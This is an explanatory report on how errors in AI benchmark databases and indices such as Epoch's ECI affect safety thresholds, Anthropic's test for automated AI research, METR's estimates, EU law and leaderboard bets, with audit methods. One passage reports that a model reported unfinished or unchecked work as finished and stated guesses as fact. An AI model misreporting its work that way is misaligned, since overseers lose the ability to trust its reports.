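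They also repeated their main analyses with other indices. Academic papers tested models that were behind the frontier, and the gap was growing, whether capability was measured with the ECI, Chatbot Arena or the Artificial Analysis index. The results varied more for how far a tested model trailed the best model from the same family. The median gap was 12.6 points on the ECI and 112 on Chatbot Arena, but zero on the Artificial Analysis index, and they could not identify why.

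The median gap of 12.6 points depends on GPT-4's release date. Gringras and Salahshoor compared only models released within 90 days of each other, and in the ECI data GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were exactly 90 days apart. That pair accounted for 2,588 of the 4,014 papers in the comparison. OpenAI gives GPT-4's release date as one day earlier, which would exclude the pair and lower the median gap to 8.5 points.

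## What happens when a safety threshold or a forecasting question is settled by a leaderboard?

Small errors matter most in yes-or-no decisions close to a cutoff, and Anthropic had to make several of these in 2026. One of its safety thresholds is roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress, and estimates of the recent pace range from 1.1 to 4.3 times the old one. The company relied mainly on other evidence, so a few wrong benchmark scores probably would not have changed its decisions. Wrong scores could more easily change the outcome of a bet that resolves by a leaderboard, because no other evidence counts.

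### A threshold at double speed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a capability threshold for automated AI research, because AI that speeds up AI development could start a feedback loop. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on the model's tests, describes two ways to cross the threshold. Either a model can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or automating research dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Acceleration from other causes, such as more staff or computing power, does not count.

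Anthropic used to test whether a model had crossed the threshold with a set of research tasks, since a model that failed them could hardly automate the company's research. By April, its models were passing nearly all of the tasks, so the company could no longer use them to rule out a crossing and added a measure based on the ECI. The new measure tracks whether capabilities are improving faster than before. If they aren't, AI cannot be speeding up progress much, but if they are, the company has to find out why.

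### The slope ratio

Anthropic's version of the index, the AECI, combines Epoch AI's public data with Anthropic's internal benchmarks, and only a few models and tests link the two. An error in one of those links could shift all of Anthropic's models relative to everyone else's and distort comparisons between companies. But a uniform shift would not change a trend based on Anthropic's models alone.

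To look for acceleration, Anthropic takes the highest AECI value each of its models reached at any setting and drops the models that did not set a record. It then picks an earlier model as a breakpoint, fits one straight line before it and another after it, and compares their slopes:

slope ratio = slope after the breakpoint ÷ slope before it

A ratio of 2 means that scores have been rising twice as fast since the breakpoint. Anthropic tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint. The notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* give the slopes in points per year:

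| Breakpoint | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The last ratio is so high because Mythos Preview was the only model after Opus 4.6, and Anthropic announced it just two months later. If its score were 2 points too high, the final slope would be about 12 points a year too steep, and the correct ratio would be 3.5. The ratio for Opus 4.5 is less sensitive to that score but closer to 2. It would have risen from 1.86 to 2 if Mythos Preview had scored about one point higher.

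Anthropic tested the result by removing groups of benchmarks and models. It also refitted the index as of each past release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it was released. The bend remained, but its size varied considerably. Anthropic said its greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks. Most of them were too easy to give a precise measure of Mythos Preview's capability.

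### Why the bend did not settle the matter

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. Its main reason came from employees' extensive use of the model, not from the index. The model did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones.

The company gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace. The most direct evidence came from interviews with the staff involved, which indicated that the gains came from human research done without significant help from AI. The company could not publish the details.

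The second reason was that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the help earlier models gave in building it, while the effect of Mythos Preview itself would appear only in later models. This also means that a steady slope in the index would not have shown that Mythos Preview was unable to speed up research.

The third reason was that productivity gains do not translate directly into faster progress, partly because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Technical staff estimated on average that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that this would speed up progress by less than a factor of two, and that doubling it would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large. The estimate of four may be too high. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* cites an outside estimate of 1.6, which would make progress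 only about 1.2 times as fast.

Anthropic looked into early claims by employees that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own, and found that the contributions were real but smaller or different than they had first seemed.

### Later models and a moving scale

The next models could show whether the bend was a lasting acceleration or a single jump. Claude Opus 4.7, released soon after Mythos Preview, was only about 1 point above the old trend of 13.6 points a year, according to its system card, while Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it. Opus 4.7 did not set a record, so its score did not count toward the slope ratio.

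In June, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's system card gave Mythos 5 a value of 161.3, compared with 158.9 for the highest-scoring version of Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 was about as far above the old trend as Mythos Preview had been. Anthropic reasoned that a growing feedback loop would have pushed Mythos 5 further above the trend, so it interpreted the data as a one-time upward shift followed by progress at the old pace.

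Opus 5 complicated this interpretation in July because it was the first Opus model above the old trend. Anthropic did not see a further change in slope but called the picture "not conclusive". In September, Anthropic returned to the idea that the April jump was a one-time event in its system card for Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic recalculates all the values whenever it updates the data, which makes it risky to compare values from different system cards:

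| Model | Value in an earlier card | Value in the September card | 95% interval in the September card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 161.3 (June) | 159.5 | 156.3 to 165.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 162.1 (July) | 160.7 | 157.4 to 167.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not yet released | 162.0 | 158.2 to 169.0 |

Comparing Mythos 5.1's September value with Mythos 5's June value gives a gain of 0.7 points, but the correct comparison, using September data for both, gives 2.5 points. Over about three months, that is a rate of roughly 10 points a year, which does not suggest acceleration, although the intervals are too wide to rule it out.

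The intervals may also be too narrow. Anthropic refits the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reports the range of the middle 95% of the results. For a simple average, results from 80% subsamples vary only half as much as results from entirely new sets of benchmarks would. If the AECI behaves similarly, an interval that fully reflected the choice of benchmarks would be about twice as wide.

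Todd reports a possible mistake in the scale. Anthropic was said to have assigned 130 to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the original June version, which would have made recent scores too high. The July and September cards name the June version, so Anthropic either corrected the mistake or did not make it in those editions. The mistake would not affect the slope ratio, because shifting or stretching the whole scale changes both slopes by the same proportion, if at all.

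### A jump or an acceleration?

Todd reports that Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index, but that outside estimates put it on trend in Epoch's public index, which had no official value for it yet. The two results are not independent, because the outside estimates came from converting Anthropic's values to the public scale. As a commenter on Todd's article points out, the conversion was mainly useful for comparing Mythos Preview with other companies' models.

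The choice of comparison could explain the disagreement. If Anthropic had been behind its competitors and then caught up, Mythos Preview could be a large jump for Anthropic and still be on the industry's trend. In METR's later analysis, the estimate of the acceleration similarly fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included other developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thought Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

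METR's 1.9 and Anthropic's one-time jump are also less contradictory than they look. Suppose that progress stayed at 13.6 points a year, apart from a single jump of 5.8 points in April 2026. The jump alone would add 1.5 × 5.8 = 8.7 points a year to the slope of a line fitted to models spread evenly from October 2025 to October 2026. Progress would appear to be 1.6 times as fast as before, which is close to the 1.7 that Mowshowitz reports for METR's data without the newest internal models.

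If there was only a jump, the apparent acceleration should fade, and the same calculation would give a ratio of about 1.2 by October 2027. If progress has sped up, the ratio will stay high. Until then, people who agree on every score can still disagree about whether the pace has changed.

Even a confirmed acceleration would count toward Anthropic's threshold only if AI had caused it. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If so, counting only AI's contribution would lower the estimate from 1.9 times the old pace to about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), and METR's 95% interval from 1.5–2.8 to 1.4–2.4. That range includes the threshold of 2, so we can't tell from the benchmark data whether the threshold has been crossed.

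Anthropic's own estimate was also close to the threshold of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company wrote in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just under 2 and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. On a trend of 14 points a year, ratios of 1.97 and 2 differ by only 0.4 points a year, which is far too small for a benchmark index to detect.

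### False alarms and missed crossings

A small example shows how few models it takes to make a slope unreliable. Suppose a company releases one model at the start of a six-month period, one in the middle and one at the end, while the true trend is 14 ECI points a year. If the last model's score is 2 points too high, the fitted slope is too steep by

2 × 0.25 ÷ (0.25² + 0² + 0.25²) = 4 points a year,

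where 0.25 is the distance in years from the middle of the period. That is more than a quarter of the true slope, and it comes from a single score.

Errors of 2 points are quite likely. Epoch AI published an interval of 151.5 to 158.4 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. If that is a 90% interval, like the others in Epoch's tables, the standard error is about 2.1 points.

If all three scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the slope has a standard error of 5.7 points a year. A company that watches for a doubling then has to choose between two kinds of mistake. It can raise a false alarm when the pace has not changed, or miss a crossing when the pace has doubled. The chances depend on where it puts the cutoff:

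| Cutoff for the slope ratio | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of a missed crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | Under 1% | 50% |

*These figures treat the earlier slope as known exactly.*

A cutoff of 2 for detecting a doubling would miss half of all exact doublings. With five models spread over a full year, a cutoff of 1.5 would reduce the risks of a missed doubling and a false alarm to well under 1% each. But the company would wait an extra six months for an answer, while progress might already be twice as fast.

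Anthropic describes using the index only to trigger a closer look. In that case, a false alarm should do less harm than a missed crossing, because an investigation takes up staff time, while a missed crossing could allow a feedback loop to continue unnoticed. That favors a low cutoff. A false alarm would do much more harm if crossing the cutoff automatically delayed a release.

Some errors also push the result in a predictable direction. Benchmarks that are nearly saturated or have wrong answer keys can hold down the newest models' scores, which hides acceleration. Training on tasks that resemble the benchmarks raises scores without an equal gain in general ability, which makes a false alarm more likely. METR raised this possibility for Mythos 5.1's strong result on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, in which a model tries to speed up the training of a small language model. Adding more models would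 not remove either bias.

### What other evidence protected

Anthropic's system cards have contained wrong scores, so how well its decisions could withstand such errors is a practical question. The April card reports a bug that restricted some models to a fifth of the text they could handle. In June, Anthropic found that its results for another training-speed task had depended on which type of processor each run happened to use. After it standardized the hardware, Mythos Preview's average speedup rose from 52 to 61 times.

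The June card also corrects the speedup published for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 16.53 times to 22.33 times. The April card lists exactly 16.53 for Claude Opus 4.5, so someone may have copied that model's correct figure into Sonnet 4.6's results, in a document meant to support a safety decision.

None of these errors affected the outcome. On the training-speed task, the models far exceeded the 4× cutoff with both the incorrect and the corrected scores, and Anthropic no longer used the tasks to decide whether a model crossed the threshold.

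Anthropic's other evidence has different weaknesses from the index. For Mythos 5, the company reviewed 886 everyday uses of the model and found 41 in which it stated an unverified guess as fact and 16 in which it reported work as finished or checked when it was not. Miscopied benchmark scores could not have produced those findings. But Anthropic selected its examples to show shortcomings, so they are better evidence of what the model did badly than of how much it sped up research overall.

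Anthropic also uses an internal benchmark called CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the causes of engineering problems that staff have already solved. The company thinks that a model capable of replacing its researchers would score at least 85%. Mythos 5.1 fell short. It also scored slightly below Opus 5, perhaps because it spent less time on each investigation, even though employees found it somewhat more useful. A cutoff on one benchmark is more vulnerable to setup effects like this than an index is, but Anthropic had other evidence suggesting that Mythos 5.1 could not replace its researchers.

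METR's tests provide a partly independent check. Before the release of Mythos 5.1, METR found that the model did especially well on tasks with clear, measurable goals but performed below expert level on two tests that called for more judgment. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. But METR also relied on 212 benchmark scores and other information supplied by Anthropic, so errors in that data could have affected both METR's assessment and Anthropic's.

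The dispute continued with Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with easily verified results, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Anthropic again decided that the model had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) disagreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, citing METR's estimate of 1.9. Full automation and dramatic acceleration are separate conditions, so a model that cannot fully automate research might still dramatically accelerate it.

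Anthropic relied on several kinds of evidence, which made its decisions less vulnerable to a wrong score but harder for outsiders to check. The most important evidence was the judgment of the company's own staff, and Anthropic withheld much of the rest. Mowshowitz complains that such assessments come down to "vibes", though he thinks they usually lead to good decisions. A published numerical cutoff would be easier to verify, but with data this noisy it could easily be wrong.

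### Benchmarks in law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 refers to benchmarks but does not tie any duty to a model's rank on a public leaderboard. It places extra obligations on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, judged by "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve.

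The law automatically presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI also uses training compute, with a cutoff of 10²⁶. Compute estimates can be wrong too, but changing a prompt or a scoring program does not affect them.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, comes closer to a benchmark trigger. A developer that follows it can skip some outside evaluation of a new model if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the older one on relevant "light-weight benchmarks", apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer must also have no reason to think that other differences between the models increase the risk.

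This comparison is most dangerous when the new model's score is too low. A tight token limit or a faulty answer parser could make a more capable model look no better than its predecessor, and the developer might then skip an evaluation the new model needed. Running both models with the same setup would prevent many such errors, but the setup can still fail for only one of them. Copying mistakes in public databases matter less here because the developer can use its own results.

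### Bets that resolve by a leaderboard

Polymarket lets people bet on which company will have the best AI model at the end of a month. The rules for August 2025 defined "best" as the highest score on Chatbot Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern Time on August 31. They specified that "style control", a statistical correction for the length and formatting of answers, should be off. If two companies tied, the one whose name came first in the alphabet would win.

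The style control rule mattered that month because the same votes produced different leaders with and without it. After OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, it led the leaderboard's default table, which had style control on, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led with it off. Anyone who read the rules carefully could have known which table counted, but the market's price was a poor guide to which model people in general would consider best.

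Precise rules prevent arguments over who won, but they do not make the measurement more accurate. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical models to Chatbot Arena, the ratings came out 17 points apart. A gap that size between two leading models could decide a market, even if voters liked them equally. A rule that takes the highest rating ignores the leaderboard's published margins of error.

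Revisions cause a different problem for questions about the ECI. Suppose a question asked whether any model released by the end of September 2026 would reach 168. The index listed GPT-6 Astra at 166 on September 16 and at 169 by October 23. Based on that model, the answer would have been no on the first date and yes on the second. Unless the rules name a date or an edition of the index, both answers are defensible.

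A forecaster who uses the results of questions settled by a leaderboard as evidence about AI progress needs to know how they were resolved. A leaderboard revision or a lucky rating can decide who wins a bet, regardless of who predicted AI progress correctly. Some of this luck averages out over many questions, but an error in one leaderboard can affect all the questions that depend on it.

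## Which checks catch the errors, and how should a forecaster allow for the rest?

Tracing a random sample of records back to their sources is the best way to find copying errors and misattributions, but nobody seems to do this regularly for AI databases. Maintainers mostly check that each record is complete and correctly formatted. A forecaster can estimate how much the remaining errors matter by refitting the trend with parts of the data left out. This is quick, but it can't reveal an error that most of the scores share.

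### A standard format for results

Every Eval Ever, the repository behind Evaluation Cards, stores results from many sources in one format. Batzner and colleagues divide each record into five blocks:

1. The source: who produced the result, whether it came from a document or a test run, and whether the evaluator was the model's developer.
2. The model: its name and developer, and the company or software that ran it.
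3. The configuration: settings such as the temperature and the token limit.
4. The results: each score with its metric, possible range and uncertainty, and whether higher is better.
5. The individual answers, which are optional: each question, the model's response and its score.

Software checks new records for missing fields and values of the wrong type, and warns of likely duplicates. It doesn't compare scores with their sources, so a record that gives 56% instead of 65% would pass. For three widely used testing programs, a converter creates the record directly from the program's output, so nobody can mistype it. But 71% of the evaluation runs come from alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, and a person or program probably extracted those from tables.

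When two scores conflict, the repository keeps both, as with LLaMA 65B's two MMLU scores. If someone submitted a third score for that model without naming the testing program, the repository would accept it with a warning. The maintainers do not decide which of two valid runs is right, so the forecaster has to choose. A forecaster who always took the highest score would mix results from different testing programs without noticing.

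Nobody edits a record once it is in the repository. To fix a small mistake, a contributor adds a new record, and the old one points to its replacement. If the source data were faulty, the maintainers mark the record as retracted and give a reason, but they keep it so that others can reproduce earlier analyses. Batzner and colleagues describe these rules as a proposal, because no dispute had yet come up. The repository holds more than 200,000 results, so the lack of disputes more likely means that few people have checked them than that they contain no mistakes.

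Many records lack the details a checker would need:

| Field | Share of records that include it |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Link to a web page or dataset | 96% |
| Metric identifier | 77% |
| Hosting platform | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Token limit | 23% |
| Number of model parameters | 3% |

*Averages over 31 source formats, each counted equally.*

A checker can usually find a starting point but can seldom confirm the setup. A field can also be filled in without reliably identifying anything. For example, the repository's list of its most-tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with about 600 runs each.

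Evaluation Cards adds automatic warnings about missing settings, incomplete documentation, who ran the test, and conflicting scores. Reuel and colleagues found that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. The warning about conflicting scores cannot work for the 98% of model-benchmark pairs with scores from only one party.

### Repeating tests question by question

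Rerunning a test can expose faults that no comparison with the source would reveal. When Batzner and colleagues reran HELM's tests, they matched the questions in the two runs by content, which worked for 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

The other three all involved Entity-Matching, a test of whether two product listings describe the same item. This was the benchmark whose row order had changed because of a newer version of a data-handling program. Both runs numbered their 1,000 questions the same way, but not one question was the same, so matching them by number would have compared answers to unrelated questions.

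The team also found out why Pythia's official answers were empty. The model had produced text, but it began each answer with a line break, which the test treated as the end of the answer. The repository's records did not show this, so the team had to check HELM's original files.

Some disagreement between runs is harmless. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, the two runs gave the same score about 92% of the time, which is consistent with randomness in how the models chose their words. If two runs of a 1,000-question test disagree at random on 80 questions, their averages will typically differ by only about one percentage point.

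Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning the roughly 230,000 tests in the repository would cost about $4,000 with a very cheap model and $370,000 with an expensive one. They assume answers of only 20 tokens, so reasoning models would cost far more. At $25 per million tokens, a model that writes 10,000 tokens per question would cost about $50 for one run of GPQA Diamond, and $800 for the 16 runs that Epoch AI usually does. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, single runs cost between $68 and $412. Rerunning therefore makes most sense for the few scores a forecast depends on.

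### What outsiders can check at Epoch AI

Epoch AI publishes question-by-question logs for most of the tests it runs itself. Outsiders can use them to recount the score and look for answers that lost points only because of their format, as many of Yi-34B-Chat's did. They have to do this by hand, because Epoch blocks bots from the logs to keep the questions out of training data.

Epoch AI does not publish logs for MATH Level 5, because of copyright discussions, and its FrontierMath logs cover only ten public questions. Most outsiders therefore had no way to find the wrong answers in FrontierMath's key. The code Epoch publishes is very close to what it ran, but not always identical. In February 2025, Epoch said it had internal links from each run to the exact version of the code and planned to make them public soon.

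When Epoch takes a score from another source, an outsider can follow Epoch's link to check that the score was copied correctly, but can examine the test itself only if the original tester published enough detail.

### How to audit an aggregator

An audit of copied scores could follow these steps:

1. Save a dated copy of the database. Epoch AI's *AI Benchmarking Hub* (2024) offers a spreadsheet file and a programming interface. The interface is better for an audit because it preserves the links between scores, models and benchmarks.
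2. Draw records at random, with extra ones from models on the frontier trend. Take no more than one record from each source table, because errors cluster.
3. Trace each record to the paper, announcement or leaderboard that first reported the result. Another aggregator does not count. If the trail ends early, classify the record as untraceable, not as wrong.
4. Have two people separately check the number, the model version, the benchmark version, the metric and the setup. Give them the labels but not the score, and ask them to look up the score themselves, because it is easy to approve a plausible number. They should check each label individually, since the paired students in the medical experiment still missed numbers that were in the wrong group.
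5. Settle any disagreements, and note the type, size and direction of each error.
6. Publish a separate error rate for each of the five items, along with the sample and the corrections.

An audit that oversamples frontier records has to weight its results to estimate the error rate of the whole database. Suppose a database has 10,000 records, of which 500 belong to frontier models. The auditors check 100 frontier records and 200 others and find four errors in each group, so the error rates are 4% and 2%. Pooling the samples gives 8 errors in 300 records, or 2.7%. But frontier records make up only 5% of the database, so the best estimate for the whole is 2.1% (0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 2%). The frontier error rate of 4% matters more for a trend line.

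A forecaster who cares about only one trend could check every record behind it. Epoch's reasoning line has 13 models. If each model has ten scores, one person spending eight minutes per score could check all 130 in about 17 hours.

For a whole database, a few hundred records are enough for a useful estimate:

| Errors found | Records checked | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 200 | 2% | 0.5% to 5% |
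| 20 | 1,000 | 2% | 1.2% to 3.1% |
| 0 | 300 | 0% | Up to about 1% |

Finding no errors does not prove that there are none. If 1% of the records were wrong, a sample of 300 would still contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.99^300).

The direction of the errors matters as much as their number. If 12 of 15 errors made scores too high, the auditors should suspect a bias, because a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only 3.5% of the time. A nine-to-six split would be little evidence of bias. But if 2% of records contain errors, the auditors would need to check about 750 records to find 15 errors.

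### Refitting the trend without part of the data

A forecaster can run several checks on the index without looking up any sources. Epoch AI's *Overview* links to public code for the ECI, and Ho and colleagues report that their original version takes at most several seconds to fit. Refitting that version with one benchmark left out at a time, and then one model at a time, would take less than an hour.

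Leaving out one benchmark at a time shows whether the trend depends on a single faulty test. The slope was fairly stable when Ho and colleagues dropped random groups of benchmarks, but this does not show which benchmark matters most. Related benchmarks are best removed together. Four of the index's current entries are versions or tiers of FrontierMath, so if the forecaster removed only one, the trend might barely change even if all four shared a problem.

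Refitting the trend line with one model left out at a time can reveal a wrong score or release date, especially for a model near the end of the line. Costa used this check when comparing the two versions of METR's time horizon. The check misses errors that affect many models equally.

Different sources can also cover different periods. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, up from the 41 in the overview. Epoch runs 13 of them itself, takes results for 32 from external leaderboards and uses developers' reports for the other 14, which are all older tests such as MMLU and GSM8K. Inflated scores on those 14 would mainly raise the values of early models, which would make the trend too flat.

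A second run that uses only third-party scores would test for this, but the forecaster would have to check who ran each test, because some external leaderboards accept submissions from developers. Dropping the developers' reports could also leave many early models with too few scores to stay in the index. The trend would then start later, which could change the slope even if every score were right. The forecaster can avoid this by comparing the two runs using only models that appear in both.

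In the closest published test, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that leading developers report with benchmarks they don't, and found no significant difference. But they sorted the data by benchmark, not by who ran each test, so they could have missed developers who score their own models generously on a benchmark that everyone uses.

### Finding wrong scores and limiting their effect

The fitted index predicts a score for every model on every benchmark, so an auditor could start with the recorded scores that differ most from the predictions. This catches only large mistakes. In Ho and colleagues' tests, predictions were typically off by about 10 percentage points, so typing 56% instead of 65% would not stand out. Some large differences also reflect real strengths and weaknesses. Claude models, for example, do better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse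 on GeoBench, a test that uses images.

A robust fitting method reduces the influence of scores that are far from the rest. Suppose four benchmarks imply ECI values of 149, 150, 151 and 170 for a model, and the last is a copying error. The average is 155, while the median, a simple robust estimate, is 150.5. Ho and colleagues' squared-error fit behaves more like the average. The software function they used has robust options, so an outsider could easily try one, but no one appears to have published such a refit. A robust fit can also underrate a real breakthrough, and it doesn't help if most of the scores are wrong in the same direction.

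Epoch AI took a different approach when it adopted a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for each model's capability. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* dates the change to November 4, 2026. The new version estimates how noisy each benchmark is, so an erratic benchmark counts for less. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected scatter around a predicted score μ is

standard deviation = 2σ√(μ(1 − μ)),

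where σ is the benchmark's scatter when the predicted score is 50%. If σ is 10 percentage points, the scatter shrinks to 4.4 points at a predicted score of 95%. A mistake of 15 points would then be 1.5 standard deviations in the middle of the scale but 3.4 near the top. One wrong score on an otherwise reliable benchmark can therefore still have a strong effect.

Epoch now also requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, which excludes models that have taken only very easy or very hard tests. Scores near 100% give only an imprecise estimate of a model's capability. In a simplified model of the ECI, *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates that a score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4 implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4. The 0.75 margin looks too small, since Epoch's 90% intervals for leading models extend about three points either way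 even though they draw on several benchmarks.

A forecaster who knows a benchmark's error rate can include it in the fit. Epoch AI puts the error rate of the original FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 at 43%, so it treats 57% as the highest possible score and rescales the results. A raw score of 52% becomes about 91%. This assumes that models got every faulty problem wrong. If a model with that raw score got a fifth of them right, its score on the sound problems would be only 76%. Epoch avoids this assumption where it can by using a model's score on version 2 instead.

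A forecaster can allow for an audit's results in a similar way, by randomly altering the share of scores that the audit found wrong, by amounts like those it found, and refitting the trend. After a few hundred repetitions, the spread of the forecast dates shows how much the copying errors matter. Ho and colleagues used artificial data in a related way to study how quickly the index could detect an acceleration. Detection took about four times as long when they raised the noise from half its normal level to four times that level.

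Forecasters should also repeat the fit from different starting points. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) rebuilt the ECI with four kinds of ability instead of one. Four of its ten runs on the same data settled on a second solution, which moved the projected dates for AI passing human levels by a few months to years. A one-number index is less likely to have this problem, and Epoch checks that its repeated runs agree.

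### Comparing two indices

If two indices built from different data show the same trend, a mistake in one database is unlikely to be the cause. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that METR's time horizon also began rising faster in 2024, by 40%, compared with 90% for the ECI. Both support an acceleration but lead to different forecasts. From a starting pace of 8.3 ECI points a year, a 40% increase gives 11.6 and a 90% increase gives 15.8. After two years the forecasts would be about eight points apart, far more than scattered copying errors would cause.

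The ECI and METR's time horizons are no longer separate measures, because Epoch now includes the time horizons in the ECI. A forecaster should refit the index without them before treating METR's results as confirmation of it. Comparing indices also won't reveal any bias they share, such as one caused by developers training models for the kinds of task that benchmarks contain.

### Adjusting the forecast

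A forecaster can allow for random errors by widening the interval slightly. Epoch's forecast for January 1, 2027 is 170, with a 90% interval of roughly five points either way. In the earlier example, where 5% of scores were wrong by 10 points, copying errors contributed a 90% margin of about one point. Even if Epoch's interval does not already include these errors, they would widen its margin only from 5 to about 5.1 points, because independent uncertainties combine as squares (√(5² + 1²)).

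If the errors may all be in the same direction, widening the interval is not enough, because its center would still be wrong. A forecaster who suspects that recent scores are 2.4 points too high should make a second forecast with those scores lowered and report both. The original forecast may be better for a bet on the published ECI, because the same inflation will probably affect the final value. The corrected forecast is better for predicting when AI will be able to do a particular kind of work.
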